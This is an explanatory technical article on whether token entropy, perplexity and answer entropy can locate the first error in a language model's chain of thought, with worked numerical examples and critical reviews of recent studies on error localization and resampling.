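# Using entropy and perplexity to find where a model's chain of thought goes wrong

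## How a model's uncertainty is measured along a chain of thought

A large language model is a program that continues text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one token according to those probabilities, and appends it to the text. Current models usually write out their reasoning before answering a hard question. Researchers call this reasoning a chain of thought, and they call the complete text, including the answer, a solution or a trace.

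The probabilities behind each token show how unsure the model was at that point. Since 2025, researchers have used them to look for the place where a solution goes wrong, so that they can retry from there, insert a hint, or keep the solution out of a training set. This approach is attractive partly because the probabilities are a by-product of generating the text, so nobody has to pay for a mathematician or a second model to read it. It is less clear what a spike in uncertainty indicates, since it may occur at the mistake itself, at an earlier choice between two methods, or at a choice between "so" and "thus".

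### Entropy, surprisal and perplexity

At each position the network outputs one raw score z(v) for every token v. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(u)/T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which the user sets. At T = 1 the learned distribution is unchanged, and a lower T shifts probability towards the most likely tokens.

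The surprisal of the token the model actually writes is −ln p(token), which is zero for a certainty and large for a long shot. Token entropy is the average surprisal over all the tokens the model might have written, each weighted by its probability:

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

Entropy and surprisal are both measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. Entropy can be calculated before a word is drawn, but the surprisal of the drawn word is known only afterwards. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, warn against confusing the two, because entropy is a property of the distribution at a position, not of the word drawn there. The same word can appear at positions with quite different entropy.

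A toy example shows the difference. A model with a vocabulary of four tokens ("so", "then", "7" and "8") is writing a two-token step that gives the sum of 3 and 4.

| Position | Probabilities | Entropy | Token written | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | so 0.55, then 0.25, 7 0.15, 8 0.05 | 1.11 | so | 0.60 |
| Second, done right | 7 0.97, the other three 0.01 each | 0.17 | 7 | 0.03 |
| Second, with a slip | 7 0.97, the other three 0.01 each | 0.17 | 8 | 4.61 |

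Entropy at the first position is close to the maximum for four tokens, which is ln 4, or 1.39, but the token written there is the most likely of the four and so has the lowest surprisal. At the slip, the model gives "7" nearly all the probability, so entropy is low even though the token written is "8", which has a probability of 1 in 100.

The negative log-likelihood of a text is the sum of its tokens' surprisals. It comes to 0.63 for "so 7" and 5.20 for "so 8". Perplexity is the exponential of the average per token:

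PPL = exp( −(1/n) Σ ln p(token j) )

The perplexity is 1.37 for the correct step and 13.5 for the faulty one. A perplexity of 13.5 means the text was as surprising as if each token had been drawn from 13.5 equally likely options, which is more than the toy vocabulary has.

Step entropy is the plain average of the token entropies in a step:

H(step) = (1/n) Σ H(j)

The entropy at this position is 0.64 whether the model writes 7 or 8. Both digits come from the same distribution, so entropy here cannot distinguish them. The wrong digit can raise entropy only at later positions, if it leaves the model less certain how to continue.

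Answer uncertainty is separate from next-word uncertainty and can be low even when next-word uncertainty is quite high. One common measure is −ln p(answer | question, steps so far), the surprisal of the whole final answer if the model answered at that point.

In real chains of thought, entropy varies widely from token to token. Wang, Yu and colleagues collected over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized open model from Alibaba, wrote while solving competition math problems. About half had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth had one above 0.672. The average over a step therefore depends mostly on a few of its tokens. Researchers call these high-entropy positions forking tokens, because the token sampled there could change how the text continues.

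### Cutting the text and scoring it

Researchers usually split a chain of thought into steps at the blank lines between paragraphs. This rule is crude because models format their text differently. In the solutions that Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected for *ProcessBench*, a set of 3,400 mathematical solutions in which experts marked the first mistake, some models added a line break after every fragment, while others packed several deductions into one long paragraph. The team therefore removed all line breaks and had another language model insert new ones. *InfoDensity* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses blank lines to split finished solutions for analysis, but uses blocks of 50 tokens during training, because a model in training formats its text irregularly. A third option is to instruct the model to write one deduction per paragraph from the start.

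A step's average entropy depends on how the chain of thought is divided into steps. For example, if ten tokens with an average entropy of 1.0 are followed by forty with an average of 0.1, treating the two groups as separate steps shows a clear peak in the first. Treating all fifty tokens as one step gives an average of 0.28, which hides that peak.

Anyone who has the model can measure its uncertainty on a finished text by feeding it the text and recording, at each position, the distribution it computes from the preceding words. This is called teacher forcing. If the same model wrote the text, and the context and temperature match, the measurements are the same as they were when the text was generated. Temperature alone makes a large difference. Setting T = 0.5 lowers the entropy at the first toy position from 1.11 to 0.69 without any change to the model itself.

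When a model reads text from another source, entropy and token probability reflect the reading model's expectations, not the writer's doubts. In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared tokens from a model's own samples with tokens from outside training texts. In the model's own samples, tokens were either probable or came from high-entropy positions. The outside texts also contained a prominent cluster of tokens with low entropy and low probability, like the "8" in the toy example, which the team named "Confident Conflicts". Such a token need not be a mistake, since the writer may have used a more exact term than the model expected. Wei and colleagues list this mismatch between reader and writer among the limits of their study, which computed entropies on ProcessBench solutions written by other models.

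Computing full entropy also requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary. These probabilities are available for models with downloadable weights, but companies that serve models over the internet provide far fewer. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) reports that OpenAI and DeepSeek provide them for at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position. Researchers handle the missing probability in different ways. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026), in *Entropy Sentinel*, leave it out of the sum, Wei and colleagues rescale the 20 probabilities to add up to one, and *Certain but not Probable?* assigns the remainder to one extra token.

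All three methods underestimate the entropy. If only the toy model's top two tokens were available at the first position, the methods would give 0.68, 0.62 and 1.00, against a true value of 1.11. With 20 tokens the error is usually small. According to *HALT* (2026), the top 20 held between 95 and 99.7 per cent of the probability across 12 models, and Memoli Buffa and Del Corro saw little difference when they repeated their analysis with the full vocabulary. The error tends to be largest where the distribution is flat, which is where the model is most uncertain, and the rescaled version can never exceed ln 20, about 3.0. Underestimation matters less for a method that only ranks positions than for one that compares them with a fixed threshold.

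### The error, the fork and the wording

A detector may be designed to find the first error, meaning the earliest step that is invalid given the problem and the steps before it, or to find a point where the outcome could still change. It may instead flag, by accident, a point where only the wording could change.

The second of these requires a measure of outcomes. A rollout is one sampled continuation from a prefix, the beginning of a chain of thought, to a final answer. The success probability of a prefix is the share of its rollouts that reach the correct answer.

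Suppose a model is asked "What is 25 × 16 − 25 × 12?" The answer is 100, but the model has learned that 25 × 12 is 325. When it computes that product, it gives this wrong value 95% of the time and never corrects it. If it factors out the 25 first, it always gets the right answer.

| Step | Alternative at this point | Entropy of the choice | Success probability, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
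| 1. "Let us work this out." | Three other openings, all equally likely | 1.39 | 43%, 43% |
| 2. "We compute the two products separately." | "We take out the factor 25" (40%) | 0.67 | 43%, 5% |
| 3. "25 × 16 = 400 and 25 × 12 = 325." | "25 × 12 = 300" (5%) | 0.20 | 5%, 0% |
| 4. "400 − 325 = 75." | None | 0 | 0%, 0% |

The first error is in step 3. The chance of success falls most at step 2, which contains no error, and entropy is highest at step 1, where the choice doesn't affect the result. A method that retries from the entropy peak would therefore return to the beginning and work fairly well, but no better than starting over. Perplexity also misses the error, because the model assigns 325 a very high probability. If the wrong product had been a rare slip, its high surprisal would have revealed it, as with the "8" in the toy example.

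Step 4 shows why researchers look for the *first* error. Its subtraction is correct but its result is useless, so whether to call the step correct is a matter of taste. Zheng and colleagues asked for the earliest mistake for this reason, and they counted missing justifications and unwarranted assumptions as mistakes, along with bad arithmetic.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, distinguish the step that introduces an error from the step where the error becomes visible. They check whether each step follows from the problem and the text before it, and whether the next step can safely build on it. A step may seem to pass the first check but fail the second. In that case, a checker that reads forwards and uses only the first check flags the error too late. They also prove that no rule using only the results of the first check can always find the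 earliest point at which trouble shows. Next-token entropy likewise depends only on the text before the token. A surge may well come a step or more after the error, in which case it would be evidence that something has gone wrong but would not show where.

Success probability has its own weaknesses. It can't be observed directly, so researchers sample N continuations, count the K that succeed and use K/N as the estimate. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) cautions that with few continuations, repeating the procedure can give a different count. If the true probability is one half, an estimate from eight continuations has a standard error of about 18 percentage points. The measure also depends on which model completes the text. *SCAN* (2025), a study of noise in such labels, points out that a model's chance of finishing correctly from a step is different from the correctness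 of the step. Its labelling rule counts a step as correct if at least one continuation succeeds. With eight continuations, this rule would label the valid step 2 above "wrong" about two times in three.

"Could still change" is also ambiguous. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) call a point improvable if some available next step would raise the expected reward by at least a set amount. The start of step 3 easily meets this definition, because writing 300 would raise the chance of success from 5 per cent to 100. But the model writes 300 there only once in twenty tries. The best place to intervene therefore depends partly on the intervention. Plain resampling succeeds more often from the start of step 2, while a hint that supplies the right product would help at step 3.

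### What the position of an error is good for

Much of the interest comes from training. In rejection sampling, researchers have a model write many solutions to each problem and keep those whose final answers match the known ones. In distillation, they then train a small "student" model to reproduce the solutions of a large "teacher" by lowering the negative log-likelihood that the student assigns to the teacher's text. Rejection sampling yields nothing for problems the teacher never solves. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) try to fill this gap in *HEAL* by repairing failed attempts. Rejection sampling also keeps solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning. In ProcessBench, experts found a faulty step in 3.5 per cent of the correctly answered solutions to grade-school problems and in 51.8 per cent of those to the hardest olympiad set.

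In reinforcement learning from checked answers, the model writes a group of solutions and a program marks each final answer right or wrong. An update then makes the tokens of right solutions more likely and those of wrong ones less likely. GRPO, a widely used version, calculates the credit for a solution as its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight solutions are right, every token in those two receives +1.73 and every token in the other six receives −0.58. In a wrong solution, the harmless opening "Let us work this out" therefore gets the same penalty as the mistaken "325". Someone who knew where the error was could leave the valid opening alone and correct only what follows.

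The idea that models mainly need help locating their mistakes goes back to *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* by Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023). They collected 2,186 solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to tasks such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects, with the first mistake, if any, marked in each. GPT-4, the best model they tested, correctly located the mistake or reported that there was none 52.87 per cent of the time. Untrained people spotted the errors with near-perfect agreement.

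The researchers then told PaLM 2 where its mistake was. The procedure cut the solution just before the faulty step, resampled that step until it came out differently (up to eight tries) and let the model finish. As a control, they did the same from a randomly chosen step. On tracking shuffled objects, resampling from the true location corrected 44 per cent of the wrong answers, and resampling from a random one corrected 20 per cent. The figures were 24 and 12 per cent on word sorting, and 18 and 5 per cent on a bracket-matching task. Roughly half the benefit on the first two tasks therefore came from trying again anywhere, so a repair method's total gain is not enough to show that it found the right place. The procedure also made some right answers wrong. Accuracy on answers that had been right fell by up to 11 percentage points with the true location and 16 with a random one, although most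 tasks had only 45 such cases. When the team simulated a locator that was right only some of the time, gains outweighed losses on most tasks once it reached 60 to 70 per cent accuracy.

Those models date from 2023, and newer ones are better at finding their own mistakes, at least under favourable conditions. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), Samanta, Magesh and colleagues had eight open models write one self-contained thought per paragraph. They then told the models that the answer was wrong and asked them to identify the first incorrect thought. Depending on the model, the prefix (the text before the chosen thought) was free of errors in 36 to 90 per cent of attempts, compared with 17 to 67 per cent when the same text was one unbroken block. Restarting from an error-free prefix led to a correct answer 2.7 times as often as restarting from one that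 still contained the mistake. Some of that gap may arise because models are more likely to both find and fix their errors on easier problems. The reference error locations came from a vote among three Claude models rather than from people.

Entropy can at best show where a chain of thought goes wrong, which may be less useful than knowing the type of error. *MMErroR* (2026) reports that, on 200 problems with images, marking the faulty step gave models a modest but consistent gain, and naming the type of error gave a larger one.

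## When falling uncertainty should mean progress towards the right answer

Entropy depends only on a model's own probabilities, whereas an answer is right or wrong whatever the model computes. Nothing guarantees that the two go together. The theory that tries to connect them concerns answer entropy, the entropy of the final answer given the question and the steps so far:

H(A) = −Σ p(a) ln p(a)

The sum runs over the possible final answers, and p(a) is the share of rollouts from that point that end in answer a. Unlike token entropy, this entropy has to be estimated from many rollouts at every prefix.

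Uncertainty can fall without the model getting any closer to the right answer. In the problem 25 × 16 − 25 × 12 from the previous section, the model always ends with either 100, which is right, or 75, which is wrong.

| Step just written | Token entropy of the choice | Chance of ending with 100 | Chance of ending with 75 | Answer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 43% | 57% | 0.68 |
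| 1. "Let us work this out." | 1.39 | 43% | 57% | 0.68 |
| 2. "We compute the two products separately." | 0.67 | 5% | 95% | 0.20 |
| 3. "25 × 16 = 400 and 25 × 12 = 325." | 0.20 | 0% | 100% | 0 |

Answer entropy never rises here, and by step 3 the model is certain of the wrong answer. A monitor that treated falling answer entropy as progress would rate this solution highly.

### Why a step lowers answer entropy on average

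Before the model chooses a method at step 2, its chance of answering 100 is the average of its chances after factoring out 25 and after computing the two products, weighted by how likely it is to choose each method: 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.43. The same is true of any answer, step and model, because each rollout from a prefix passes through one of its possible next steps.

Entropy is a concave function, so a mixture of distributions has at least as much entropy as its components do on average. In the example, answer entropy is 0.68 before the choice and averages 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12 after it. The difference, 0.56 nats, is the mutual information between the step and the answer. Mutual information is never negative and is zero only when the choice of step has no effect on the answer, as with the four openings in step 1. By the chain rule, the information each step adds about the answer,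 given the steps before it, sums to the information in the whole text. *IAPO* (2026), a method for training models to reason in fewer tokens, uses this rule to divide a solution's information about its answer among the tokens.

This argument doesn't depend on whether the model's answers are right, so it holds equally well for a model that is always wrong. Averaged over the steps the model might write, the probability of the right answer doesn't change. It is 43 per cent before the choice in step 2 and 43 per cent on average afterwards. The average *log*-probability of the right answer can only stay level or fall, because the logarithm is also concave. At step 2 it falls by 0.95 nats.

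Falling entropy indicates progress only if the model is also becoming more likely to give the right answer. With two possible answers, that depends on which one the model already favours. If the model gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time, a step that takes it to 95 per cent lowers entropy and a step that takes it to 60 per cent raises it. If it starts at 20 per cent, a step down to 5 per cent lowers entropy and a step up to 40 per cent raises it. Unless a step reverses the model's preference, lower entropy means more confidence in the answer it already favoured.

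### The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption

Gonzàlez I Català, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, state what has to be true for entropy to track correctness. Let δ(k) be the fall in answer entropy at token k, and let Δ(k) be the rise in the log-probability of the right answer at the same token. The assumption is that

E[ Δ(k) | δ(k) > 0 ] ≥ ε(k) > 0

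In words, when a token lowers answer entropy, it also raises the log-probability of the right answer on average. The team proves that this does not always hold, using a model that is evenly split between a right and a wrong answer. The next token is equally likely to move the split to 90:10 in favor of either answer. Entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33 either way, but the log-probability of the right answer changes by +0.59 or −1.61, an average of −0.51.

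An earlier version of the paper, from April 2026, instead requires the mutual information between the prefix and the *true* answer, given the question, to be positive. Taken literally, that is impossible for a maths problem with one right answer. The question already determines the answer, so the prefix can't add information about it, even though the model still has to calculate it. The later version avoids this by using the model's own probabilities.

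If the assumption holds, a fall in answer entropy is evidence of progress on average, and solutions that settle early are more likely to be right. High answer entropy limits accuracy even without the assumption. With ten possible answers and an answer entropy of 1.5 nats, a model gives its most common answer at most 63 per cent of the time, so it can't be right more often than that. Low entropy doesn't guarantee high accuracy, because a model can also settle on a wrong answer.

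There is reason to expect real models to satisfy the assumption because of how they are trained. People tend to write solutions that narrow down the answer as they go, and training brings a model's distribution closer to that of its training text. The team proves that a model close enough to such text will also write informative prefixes, but these are informative about the answer the model itself will give, which may not be the correct one. They argue that training on worked solutions with correct answers makes the two more likely to match.

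They do not test the assumption directly. Instead, they sample one solution per question, draw 16 rollouts at regular intervals along it, and correlate answer entropy with the surprisal of the right answer. A correlation near +1 means that the right answer gains whenever entropy falls. A negative one means that the model becomes surer as it moves away from the truth. These are some of the averages from the April version, which covered eleven models:

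| Model | Training | GSM8K (school word problems) | SVAMP (simple arithmetic) | ARC (science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Base | −0.53 | 0.17 | −0.21 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Instruction-tuned | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Base | −0.36 | 0.42 | −0.37 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Instruction-tuned | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Base | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Instruction-tuned | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
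| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Trained on reasoning examples | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | The same, then reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.89 |

Base models have learned only to continue text, while instruction-tuned models have also been trained on example responses. Instruction tuning turned the negative values positive, although it made little difference to Llama on SVAMP. Reinforcement learning slightly lowered the correlation in the Olmo pair, the only one here that isolates its effect.

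The later version covers sixteen models, including some larger ones, and adds competition problems from the MATH dataset. Alignment again fails in some base models. On MATH, it holds for some models and fails for others. The team suggests that this depends on a model's capacity relative to the task's difficulty. Within each model family, larger models tended to score higher. As the team fine-tuned the base Gemma-2-2B on GSM8K solutions, its correlation rose from negative to positive. Shuffling the words of each prefix reduced the instruction-tuned Qwen's correlation from 0.74 to about zero, so the effect does not come from length alone.

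Much of this pattern may reflect accuracy. The correlation will usually be positive when a solution ends confidently on the right answer and negative when it ends confidently on a wrong one. A model's average correlation should therefore rise with the share of problems it solves, and fine-tuning on GSM8K probably raised that share too. The results suggest that answer entropy is most trustworthy on problems the model can mostly solve, where checking is least needed. The solutions were also short, with a limit of 600 tokens.

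### Measuring whether a step helped

*Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (Guo, 2025) defines a step's usefulness as how much it reduces answer entropy. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B generated solutions to nearly 5,000 MATH problems. After each step, Guo appended the correct answer and averaged the token entropy of a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, over the answer's tokens. This takes much less compute than sampling rollouts.

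In solutions that ended correctly, this entropy fell earlier and more steeply. Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy ranged from 63 per cent in precalculus and intermediate algebra to 95 per cent in algebra. In the subjects where it was less accurate, the entropy of wrong solutions was generally flat or rising. In the easier subjects it could fall, but it stayed higher than in the correct solutions. Each curve averages many solutions that Guo stretched or compressed to the same number of steps, so it is weak evidence about any particular step in a single solution.

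The method also gives the reader model part of the correct answer while it predicts the rest, so a wrong solution might raise entropy just because it conflicts with the answer that follows. Guo separately measured the surprisal of the correct answer, which should fall as a good solution proceeds. This surprisal did not consistently distinguish right solutions from wrong ones, and it was often lower in the wrong ones. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that entropy falls because the correct answer is becoming more probable.

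Zhao (2026), in *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability*, used rollouts instead. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct attempted 300 GSM8K problems, and Zhao sampled five completions after every step to estimate answer entropy. In 221 of the solutions, entropy never rose between steps by more than a tiny tolerance, and 68.8 per cent of these were right, compared with 46.8 per cent of the other 79. Even so, 69 of the 221 were wrong, like the worked example above. The total fall in entropy did not predict correctness, and was slightly larger on average in wrong solutions (0.68 against 0.59).

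The gap between the two groups was 11.5 percentage points on the full set of 1,319 GSM8K problems and 33.3 points on 500 MATH problems. When Zhao repeated the small GSM8K experiment with three random seeds, the gap ranged from 5 to 14 points, so the original 22 was probably high. Sampling three complete solutions and ranking the answers by agreement did slightly better and used fewer tokens. Among solutions in which entropy rose at least once, the size of the largest rise was unrelated to correctness.

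You also can't tell from an entropy curve which answer is becoming more likely. If 100 and 75 swapped places in the table at the start of this section, the entropy column would stay the same. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, prove this in general and observe it across sixteen models and four datasets. Solutions to the same question could have similar entropy curves but differ in which answer was leading and whether it was right.

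They classify failures by whether the right answer ever led. In an "escape" it leads at first and then loses the lead, so there is a turning point to look for. In a "never discovered" failure it never leads. The worked example is of the second type because the right answer, 100, starts at 43 per cent and never leads. Step 2 still removes most of its remaining chance, and tracking only the leading answer would miss that loss.

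### From answer entropy to the place of an error

Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, come closest to a theorem about where an error lies. They treat a solution as a chain of operations and suppose that the model never learned the operation needed at step k. If the result of the wrong operation carries no information about the result of the right one, then neither step k nor any later step adds information about the correct answer, so the error is at the first step that adds none. This condition is strong, because a sum that is off by one still narrows down the true total considerably.

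To estimate the gain, the team trains a second model to predict the correct answer from the reasoning so far, and measures how much each step reduces that model's surprisal. In one test, Llama-3-8B had to compute 3x, then 2y, then 3x + 2y for numbers up to 100,000. It got these steps right 80, 98 and 42 per cent of the time, with gains of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.03, so the gain was lowest at the step the model most often got wrong. Success probability was less helpful here. The difficulty lay in the numbers themselves, so only 5 to 7 per cent of rollouts from the first two steps succeeded, and a detector based on rollouts wrongly flagged 86 per cent of the correct steps.

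The team also used PRM800K, a set of GPT-4 solutions to MATH problems in which people labelled each step. Correct steps had an average gain of 0.168 and wrong ones 0.058. Neutral steps averaged −0.011, less than wrong ones, so the measure partly reflects whether a step was useful rather than whether it was valid. On a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong steps, the measure caught 84 per cent of the wrong steps and falsely flagged 37 per cent of the correct ones. At those rates, a ten-step solution with one wrong step would produce about three false alarms. The method also needs the correct answer, so it can sort training data but can't monitor a model on a new problem.

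Most detectors have neither the answer nor the rollouts, and measure token entropy at a single position. The best argument for doing so is that a token can't carry more information about the answer, on average, than its own entropy. In the worked example, the choice at step 2 has an entropy of 0.67 nats and carries 0.56 nats of information about the answer, while the choice at step 3 has an entropy of 0.20 nats, all of which is information about the answer. Wang and colleagues found near-zero entropy at about half of all positions, so those positions can carry little information about the answer, on average. *ARES* (2025) accordingly predicts that information about the correct answer concentrates in high-entropy stretches. *ERR+* (2026) provides some indirect support, reporting that the running average of token entropy falls more sharply in correct solutions than in incorrect ones.

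The bound works in only one direction, because a high-entropy choice, such as the opening in step 1, may carry no information about the answer. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) describes the same problem for near-synonyms. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that fewer than 10 per cent of high-entropy tokens are used for planning.

The bound also applies to the average over all the tokens a model might have written, not to the single wrong token it wrote. The stray "8" in the previous section's toy sum was a wrong token at a position with low entropy. If a model always writes that 25 × 12 is 325, entropy at the faulty step is zero.

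Even an exact measurement of answer entropy would not reliably show where the reasoning goes wrong. In the worked example, the valid choice of method at step 2 carries almost three times as much information as the false product at step 3. *REWIND* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives conditions under which a jump in token entropy marks a split between interpretations, but cautions that finding such a split does not guarantee finding the cause of an error.

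## Measurements on solutions whose errors have been labelled

To find out whether entropy rises where reasoning fails, researchers need solutions whose errors a person or a stronger model has already marked. To test this, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small open reasoning model, solve problems from two American school mathematics contests, the AMC and the harder AIME. They split the solutions into steps at blank lines. Google's Gemini 3 Pro judged whether each step was valid, and people checked its labels. The paper calls an invalid step that directly follows a valid one a failure onset.

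### Early failures with a spike in entropy

More than 85 per cent of the onsets fell in the first 30 per cent of the solution, and 43.5 per cent of the failed solutions had exactly one invalid step. Failed solutions were much longer than successful ones. Most of the extra text came after the onset, where the model continued to reason plausibly from a false premise.

Step entropy spiked at the onset of the error relative to the surrounding steps. Invalid steps also had higher average entropy than valid ones (p < 0.001). Valid steps clustered at low values, while invalid steps had a long tail of high values.

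The team then cut each failed solution after the last valid step and sampled new continuations. In more than 20 per cent of cases, at least one continuation reached the right answer. Some of these failures were therefore avoidable, but the measure requires only one success, so the figure rises with the number of continuations sampled. The study also has no control that resamples from random positions. In the paper's benchmark runs, the same model solved 57 per cent of AMC problems and 20 per cent of AIME 2024 problems, so a retry from any point would probably have fixed some failures. The paper then uses the entropy spikes as triggers in GUARD, a method that intervenes while the model is answering.

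The paper gives two versions of its labelling rule. In one, a step is invalid if it introduces an error that prevents the model from reaching the correct answer. In the other, a step is invalid if it doesn't follow from the problem and the steps before it. Under the first version, a mistaken step that the model later corrects counts as valid, so the results wouldn't show whether entropy rises at mistakes in general.

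The first wording also encourages labellers to judge with hindsight. Someone who knows that a solution failed may look for the earliest step they could blame, which may be a choice of method rather than an error. In the earlier example of 25 × 16 − 25 × 12, a strict labeller would mark step 3, which contains the false product, but one thinking about the outcome might mark step 2, where the model chose the method it usually gets wrong. Entropy was higher at that choice than at the false product. If Gemini tends to mark such choices as errors, its labels will agree with entropy partly because of how the team defined an error.

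Measuring position as a share of total length has a similar effect. An error at step 12 is 60 per cent of the way through a 20-step solution but only 20 per cent of the way through a 60-step one. Failed solutions run on after the error, so their errors appear to start early. The benchmark runs had a limit of 10,000 tokens, and the model used 8,900 on average for AIME 2024, so many of its failures there were probably solutions that reached the limit before finishing.

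The early position of the onsets also affects the entropy comparison. Entropy tends to be higher near the start of a chain of thought, so invalid steps that are mostly early would have a higher average than valid steps from throughout the text, even if errors had no effect on entropy. The spike relative to neighbouring steps is better evidence because it largely avoids this problem. However, the study doesn't report how often the highest-entropy step was the onset.

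### Failures that come late

In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) also found that failures come late, though they used a different definition. They studied wrong solutions by two Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and sampled rollouts from prefixes along each solution to find the point of no return. This is the first step after which the success probability stays at or below 10 per cent at every prefix they tested. Its median position was 70 per cent of the way through the solution for the smaller model and 75 per cent for the larger one.

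Both findings can be true. A model may make an error early but keep a fair chance of noticing it for several thousand tokens, so its success probability collapses only much later. The studies also used different models and problems, and divided solutions into steps differently. Subhnil and colleagues merged paragraphs until each step had at least 400 tokens.

More than half of the wrong solutions had no such turning point, because the success probability was already 10 per cent or less before the model had written anything. Others were still recoverable at every tested prefix. A method that always returns a breakpoint will return one for these solutions too.

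### Errors that cause other errors

Long chains of thought often contain many errors, and some of them follow from others. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the original errors from their consequences in *FoE* ("Forest of Errors"). A strong language model listed every error in a solution. For each error, a language model then scored the earlier ones from 1 to 5 on how likely they were to have caused it, starting with the nearest. The first to score at least 4 became its parent, and an error without a parent became a root. The model's yes-or-no verdicts matched those of human experts on 94 per cent of 500 test pairs.

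The root errors mattered most. When the team corrected a later error but left its ancestor in the text, the ancestor soon led to a new error in 84 per cent of cases. Correcting the root reduced the number of errors in its tree to 42 per cent of the number without the correction.

To compare errors with entropy, the team took Qwen3-8B's solutions to mathematics and science problems and computed the mean and variance of token entropy over the last 15 tokens at each point. A value counted as high if it was in the top quarter. These are the rates for the first solution in each chain of thought, since reasoning models often work out several:

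| Mean entropy | Variance of entropy | Rate of any error | Rate of root errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 8.2% | 1.4% |
| High | Low | 24.5% | 6.3% |
| Low | High | 19.8% | 5.2% |
| High | High | 31.2% | 18.7% |

Root errors were about 13 times as common where entropy and variance were both high as where both were low. High entropy alone raised the rate much less. The team's explanation is that entropy can also be high when several good continuations exist, and variance can be high when the reasoning moves validly from one stage to the next.

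They also measured how well these features predict a root error, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC). AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen error scores higher than a randomly chosen non-error, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Mean entropy alone had an AUC of 0.64 and variance alone 0.62. Using both gave 0.72, and adding their product gave 0.82.

There are reasons to treat these figures with caution. The rates can't be shares of all tokens, although the appendix describes them that way. A rate of 8 per cent would mean 80 errors in every thousand tokens, but the team counted about 49 errors in the average first solution to an AIME problem, which usually runs to thousands of tokens. The appendix still contains a drafting instruction to fill in the p-values, next to a table that already gives them.

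### From a higher average to the right step

Wei and colleagues tested directly whether a change in entropy can identify the faulty step, and found that it could not. Using part of ProcessBench and five models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters, they calculated how far step entropy had fallen since the previous step. They compared first errors with correct steps, and excluded everything after the first error so that its consequences would not affect the comparison.

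The AUC was between 0.49 and 0.53 on all five models. The averages of the two groups of steps differed by at most 0.12 standard deviations.

This is hard to reconcile with the spike that Zhu and colleagues found. In this test, a spike at the error would mean that entropy rose there but fell at correct steps, which would put the AUC well above 0.5. The results may differ because Wei and colleagues' models were reading solutions written by other models. They may also differ because the ProcessBench experts marked the earliest mistake, whatever its effect on the answer, while Gemini may have marked the step that decided the outcome. The ProcessBench solutions were also short, averaging four to six steps, so a single step could contain both a choice of method and the calculation that followed.

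Even a real difference in averages between valid and invalid steps may be of little use for finding an error, because the two groups can still overlap almost completely. With 1,000 steps in each group, a gap of only 0.15 standard deviations is enough for p < 0.001, but it corresponds to an AUC of about 0.54.

A locator also has to beat every other step in the solution at once. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and one error, and the scores of valid and invalid steps follow bell curves of equal width. The highest-scoring step is then the error this often:

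| AUC | Where a value like this occurs | Highest score is the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Guessing | 5% |
| 0.53 | Best result of Wei and colleagues | 6% |
| 0.64 | Mean entropy alone, Jiang and colleagues | 12% |
| 0.82 | Mean, variance and their product, Jiang and colleagues | 31% |

Choosing the highest-scoring step would miss the labelled error more than two-thirds of the time, even though an AUC of 0.82 would be respectable in many fields.

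### What a flag is worth when errors are rare

Many methods flag a fixed share of steps instead of choosing one. Suppose a solution has 50 steps, one of them the first error, and a detector flags the five steps with the highest entropy. If those five include the error half the time, the detector is quite informative, because it flags any given valid step only 9 per cent of the time. But nine in ten of its flags are false, because it flags five steps in every solution and catches the error in only half of them.

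| How the five steps are chosen | Error among the five | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 10% | 2% |
| At random from the first 15 steps | 28% | 6% |
| By a detector that catches half the errors | 50% | 10% |
| By a detector that catches every error | 100% | 20% |

The second row uses the finding that 85 per cent of onsets fall in the first 30 per cent of the solution. Knowing that errors come early nearly triples the hit rate without any measurement of entropy. A fair test of an entropy detector should therefore compare it with a rule based on position as well as with random steps.

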